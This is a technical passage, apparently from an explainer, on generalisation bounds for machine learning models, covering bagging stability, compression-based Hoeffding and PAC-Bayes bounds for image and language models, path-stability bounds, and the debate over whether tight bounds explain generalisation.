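The prediction of a random bag cannot be strongly correlated with many independent events at once, since the squares of the correlations add up to at most 1. Its variance is also at most 1/4, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_i^2\le\frac{p}{4(1-p)}.$$

For bags of half the data, the right-hand side is 1/4. At most 100 training examples can then each change a given prediction by more than 0.05, however large the training set is. This holds for every training set and every test point, without the i.i.d. assumption. Soloff and colleagues show that the guarantee cannot be improved by more than a constant factor without knowing more about the algorithm.

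The guarantee allows a few examples to have a large effect on a prediction, and for a memorising algorithm these include the test point. If the lookup table of coin flips is bagged using half the data per bag, a stored label of 1 appears in half of the bags, so the averaged table outputs 0.5 for it and 0 for a new number. With the loss |w − z|, the training loss is 0.25 and the population risk is 0.5, so bagging has halved the table's gap. Bags of 1% of the data would reduce the gap to 0.005, but each table would then see only 1% of the examples. For bags of moderate size, the theorem therefore supports using the leave-one-out error, not the training error, to estimate the population risk, as in the nearest-neighbour work of the 1970s.

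Bagging also requires training many models. With 10,000 examples and bags half that size, averaging over all possible bags guarantees that at most 1% of examples would change a prediction by more than 0.05 if removed. With a finite number of bags, it takes about 4,800 trained models to guarantee that at most 2% would change it by more than 0.1. In simulations with 10,000 models, Soloff and colleagues used bagging to stabilise a deep regression tree and a logistic regression with 500 examples and 200 features. A network with 40 hidden units was nearly stable enough without bagging, and bagging made it more stable.

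Soloff and colleagues cite a theorem by Kim and Barber showing that retraining an algorithm on altered data and watching its predictions cannot reliably verify stability unless there is much more data than the algorithm trains on. Suppose a test can run the algorithm but not inspect how it works, and wrongly certifies an unstable algorithm at most 5% of the time. If stability means that at most 5% of examples matter, and the test has only as many examples as the algorithm trains on, it will certify a stable algorithm at most 5.3% of the time. Abstract Gradient Training avoids this limit because it uses the details of the training procedure.

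### Hoeffding's inequality with unequal weights

The figure of 14.9 for a network with a million weights came from a union bound with equal shares of δ. To derive the bound for unequal shares, give each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most 1. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that its population risk exceeds its empirical risk by t or more by exp(−2nt²/M²). Set this equal to δP(h) and solve for t:

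$$t(h)=M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The models' failure probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h on the list, including the one that training returns, has a gap of at most t(h).

Suppose the teacher with 200 records expects a threshold of 50, gives it half the total weight, and divides the rest equally among the other 100. If training picks 50, the bound is 0.096 instead of 0.138. If it picks another threshold, the bound rises only to 0.144. Wilson stresses that the weights need not be correct, because a poor choice makes the bound larger but not invalid. The only strict requirement is that the weights don't depend on the training data.

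For neural networks, a natural choice is to give models with short descriptions more weight. If a file of C bits is enough to reconstruct the network, given its architecture, there is a valid choice of weights with

$$\ln\frac1{P(h)}\le C\ln2+2\ln C.$$

The small extra term accounts for recording the file's length. Wilson's method is to train the network, compress it, and put the compressed file's size into the bound. This table shows the result for an error rate at δ = 0.05, with training sets the size of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

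| File size | Bound on the gap, 50,000 images | Bound on the gap, 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 10 KB | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 100 KB | 2.4 | 0.47 |
| 1 MB | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 MB | 14.9 | 2.9 |

A million 32-bit weights take up the 4 MB in the last row. On CIFAR-10, the file has to be smaller than about 18 KB for the bound to be informative. One method is to train only a few thousand numbers, round them, and compute all the weights from them with a fixed rule. For example, 2,000 numbers of four bits each take up 1 KB.

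A file that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes needs about 166,000 bits, because fewer bits cannot distinguish between all the possible labellings. At that size the bound is 1.07, so it gives no useful guarantee for a network that has memorised random labels, whatever the compression method.

### Results for image models

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed a bound for networks trained on MNIST that was non-vacuous for true labels and vacuous for random ones. Their networks were stochastic, with weights drawn from a distribution learned in training.

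A year later, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first such guarantees at a practical scale by compressing an ordinarily trained network, but described its bounds as far from tight. It said the bound would be sharp if a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy on ImageNet fitted into 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size the paper had reached. This is consistent with the formula above, which at 30 KiB limits the gap to 0.26 and the error rate to 36%, compared with the network's 30% test error. At 300 KiB, the limit on the error rate would be 92%.

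*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), by Sanae Lotfi and co-authors, compressed networks much further. According to Wilson, it showed with at least 95% confidence that a CIFAR-10 model with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6%.

### Results for language models

The loss of a language model is usually the number of bits it needs to encode the next *token*, a word or part of a word. This loss has no maximum, because the model may give the true token a probability close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, also by Lotfi and co-authors, limits the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess. If the guess has a tenth of the weight and there are 32,000 possible tokens, the loss can't exceed 18.3 bits. With this change and extreme compression, the paper gave the first non-vacuous bounds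 for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. The larger models compressed better and had tighter bounds.

Earlier bounds for language models counted each document as one example, and the compressed models they covered wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counts tokens instead. Tokens in a document are not independent, but the loss on each one, minus its expected value given the preceding text, averages zero given that text. This is enough to apply Hoeffding's lemma to each token in turn, as in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality. The resulting bound covers the loss on a newly drawn next token when the preceding text comes from the training data, which is weaker than a bound for new documents.

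Counting tokens instead of documents makes the bound for a given file size about 32 times smaller if each document has 1,000 tokens, which allows much larger files. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bits each and two trillion training tokens, the formula limits the gap to 0.16M. That is about 3 bits for M = 18.3, compared with a loss of 15 bits for a uniform guess among 32,000 tokens. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, including models that people use in practice.

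A bound for a language model counts as non-vacuous if it is merely better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with the number of internal features that a model uses. For GPT-2 Small, its bound was 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for a uniform guess and a measured loss of 7.37. With a calibration sample of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound rose to a vacuous 20.11. For the larger Gemma-2B, the two bounds were 13.60 and 15.42 bits, both below the 17.97 of a uniform guess. In July, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addressed training in which a program can check the model's answers.

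### PAC-Bayes bounds

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the weighted bound from single models to distributions over models. The user again fixes P before seeing the data, and training returns a distribution Q. Up to a small logarithmic term, the average gap of a model drawn from Q is at most M√((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. If Q always returns the same model h, KL equals ln(1/P(h)) and the bound reduces to the weighted Hoeffding bound. Spreading Q over many good models makes the bound smaller. If about a million weight settings with equal P fit the data equally well, choosing among them at random lowers KL by about 20 bits compared with always returning one of them. Flat minima contain many such settings, which is one reason to expect them to generalise well. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* gives a version for a single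 model drawn from Q, with ln(Q(h)/P(h)) in place of KL.

### Stability along the training path

A training run passes through thousands of models, and the user may stop at any of them. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest generalisation gap along the whole path. Earlier bounds of this kind included a term for the mutual information between the training data and the path, which nobody can compute for common training methods. The paper replaces that term with a stability parameter.

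Suppose someone replaces one training example and trains again with the same random choices. The path parameter, γ_path, limits how much the loss of any model on the old path can differ from that of its counterpart on the new one. For any block size J that divides n, and losses between 0 and 1, the largest gap along a path of T models is on average at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{J}}+2J\gamma_{\text{path}}.$$

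The logarithm comes from counting the models on the path, as in the union bound. The general form of the theorem replaces the square root with the Rademacher complexity of the path, and it includes older results as special cases. A block size of 1 and a path with a single model give the usual stability bound, up to a factor of two. If the set of models doesn't depend on the data, γ_path is zero, and setting J = n gives a uniform-convergence bound.

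Tuci and colleagues fine-tuned two networks for 500 steps, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a graph network, GraphSAGE, on MNIST digits converted to graphs. These results are for batches of 64 examples, with gaps and bounds in percentage points.

| Network | Step size | Estimated γ_path | Largest measured gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.0001 | 0.00047 | 10.2 | 104 |
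| Vision transformer | 0.00001 | 0.00022 | 7.2 | 68 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.0001 | 0.00026 | 5.5 | 76 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 4.6 | 48 |

Most of the bound comes from the length of the path. In the last row, with blocks of 250 examples, the square-root term contributes 44.6 points and the stability term contributes 3.2.

These figures are estimates, not guarantees. Tuci and colleagues replaced 50 examples, trained again and compared losses on 500 held-out points, and they acknowledge that this underestimates γ_path. The underestimate may be large. If the prediction at a single held-out point changed between right and wrong, γ_path would be 0.02 for that run under the worst-case definition, or 0.004 after averaging over five runs. The published values are far lower, which suggests that the estimate averages over points, whereas the theorem requires the worst one. γ_path can also grow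 like T²/n when Tuci and colleagues derive it from the ordinary stability of each step. The theorem also bounds only the average over training sets.

Other versions of the bound replace the number of models with a measure of the path's shape, such as the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting its points. A path that stays in a few tight clusters counts as simpler than one that spreads out. If γ_path shrinks like 1/n, these bounds shrink only like n^(−1/3). *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* recommends PAC-Bayes bounds when a good P is available. It describes the stability approach as the only one known for optimisers such as Adam, for which nobody can control the mutual information. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the same two approaches.

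### Compared with a held-out test

A held-out test is almost always a better way to certify a finished network. The 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10 is remarkable for a calculation that uses only training images, but a network with 5% error on 10,000 held-out images would have a held-out bound of 6.4%.

Some of the computed bounds still need held-out data. In the language-model tests, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used 500 validation examples. With 100 values of k, their correction for the size of this set is at least 0.039M, and the default smoothing factor raises this to 0.15M. Hoeffding's inequality on the same 500 examples would bound the gap between the network's population risk and its validation loss by 0.061M, and would apply to the trained network rather than to an average over training sets.

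Weighted Hoeffding and PAC-Bayes bounds have the advantage that every example can be used for training. This matters when data is scarce, but the bounds are also weakest then, because the model's description length divided by n is large.

### Certifying a model and explaining it

Even when a test set gives a better guarantee of a network's performance, a bound might still explain why the network generalises. Wilson argues that compression bounds do this. They give different values for true and random labels and can improve as networks grow. The 2022 compression paper similarly claims that compression alone explains many of the generalisation properties of neural networks.

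*Position* (2025), which argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, disputes that a tight bound explains generalisation. Compression often raises the training error, but the bound can still be small because the compressed network has such a short description. The bound then reflects the compression method more than the original network, which may have almost no training error. The paper also found that the KL term of these bounds stays almost constant as the training set grows. The bound can still be useful, because dividing a constant by n under a square root gives a rate of n^(−1/2), close to the rates that Nagarajan and Kolter measured for the test error. But the improvement comes entirely from the division by n, and the complexity measure doesn't capture how the learning problem changes with more data.

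Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that bounds for the largest language models no longer depend on extreme compression. A guarantee for the compressed network can also be extended to the original, whose error rate is at most that of the compressed network plus the rate at which the two networks disagree. Measuring the disagreement takes fresh inputs but no labels, so it is cheaper than a held-out test when labels are expensive.

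The meaning of "simple" is also unclear, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Wilson answers that changing the programming language changes the length by at most the size of a compiler, typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. This is convincing for a language model, but on CIFAR-10 the bound is vacuous if the description exceeds 18 KB, so a few kilobytes can decide whether it is useful. Choosing the architecture after seeing the data adds very little to the description, only ten bits if researchers had tried a thousand architectures on CIFAR-10.

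Ebtekar and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Any choice of P amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, and most conceivable labellings have no short description in any given language. The theorem guarantees that a network generalises if it has a short description and fits the data, but it doesn't explain why photographs and text allow such networks, or why training finds them. Wilson cites experiments in which neural networks, especially large transformers, favoured simple functions, and in which real data was simple in the same sense. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks have the stronger preference.
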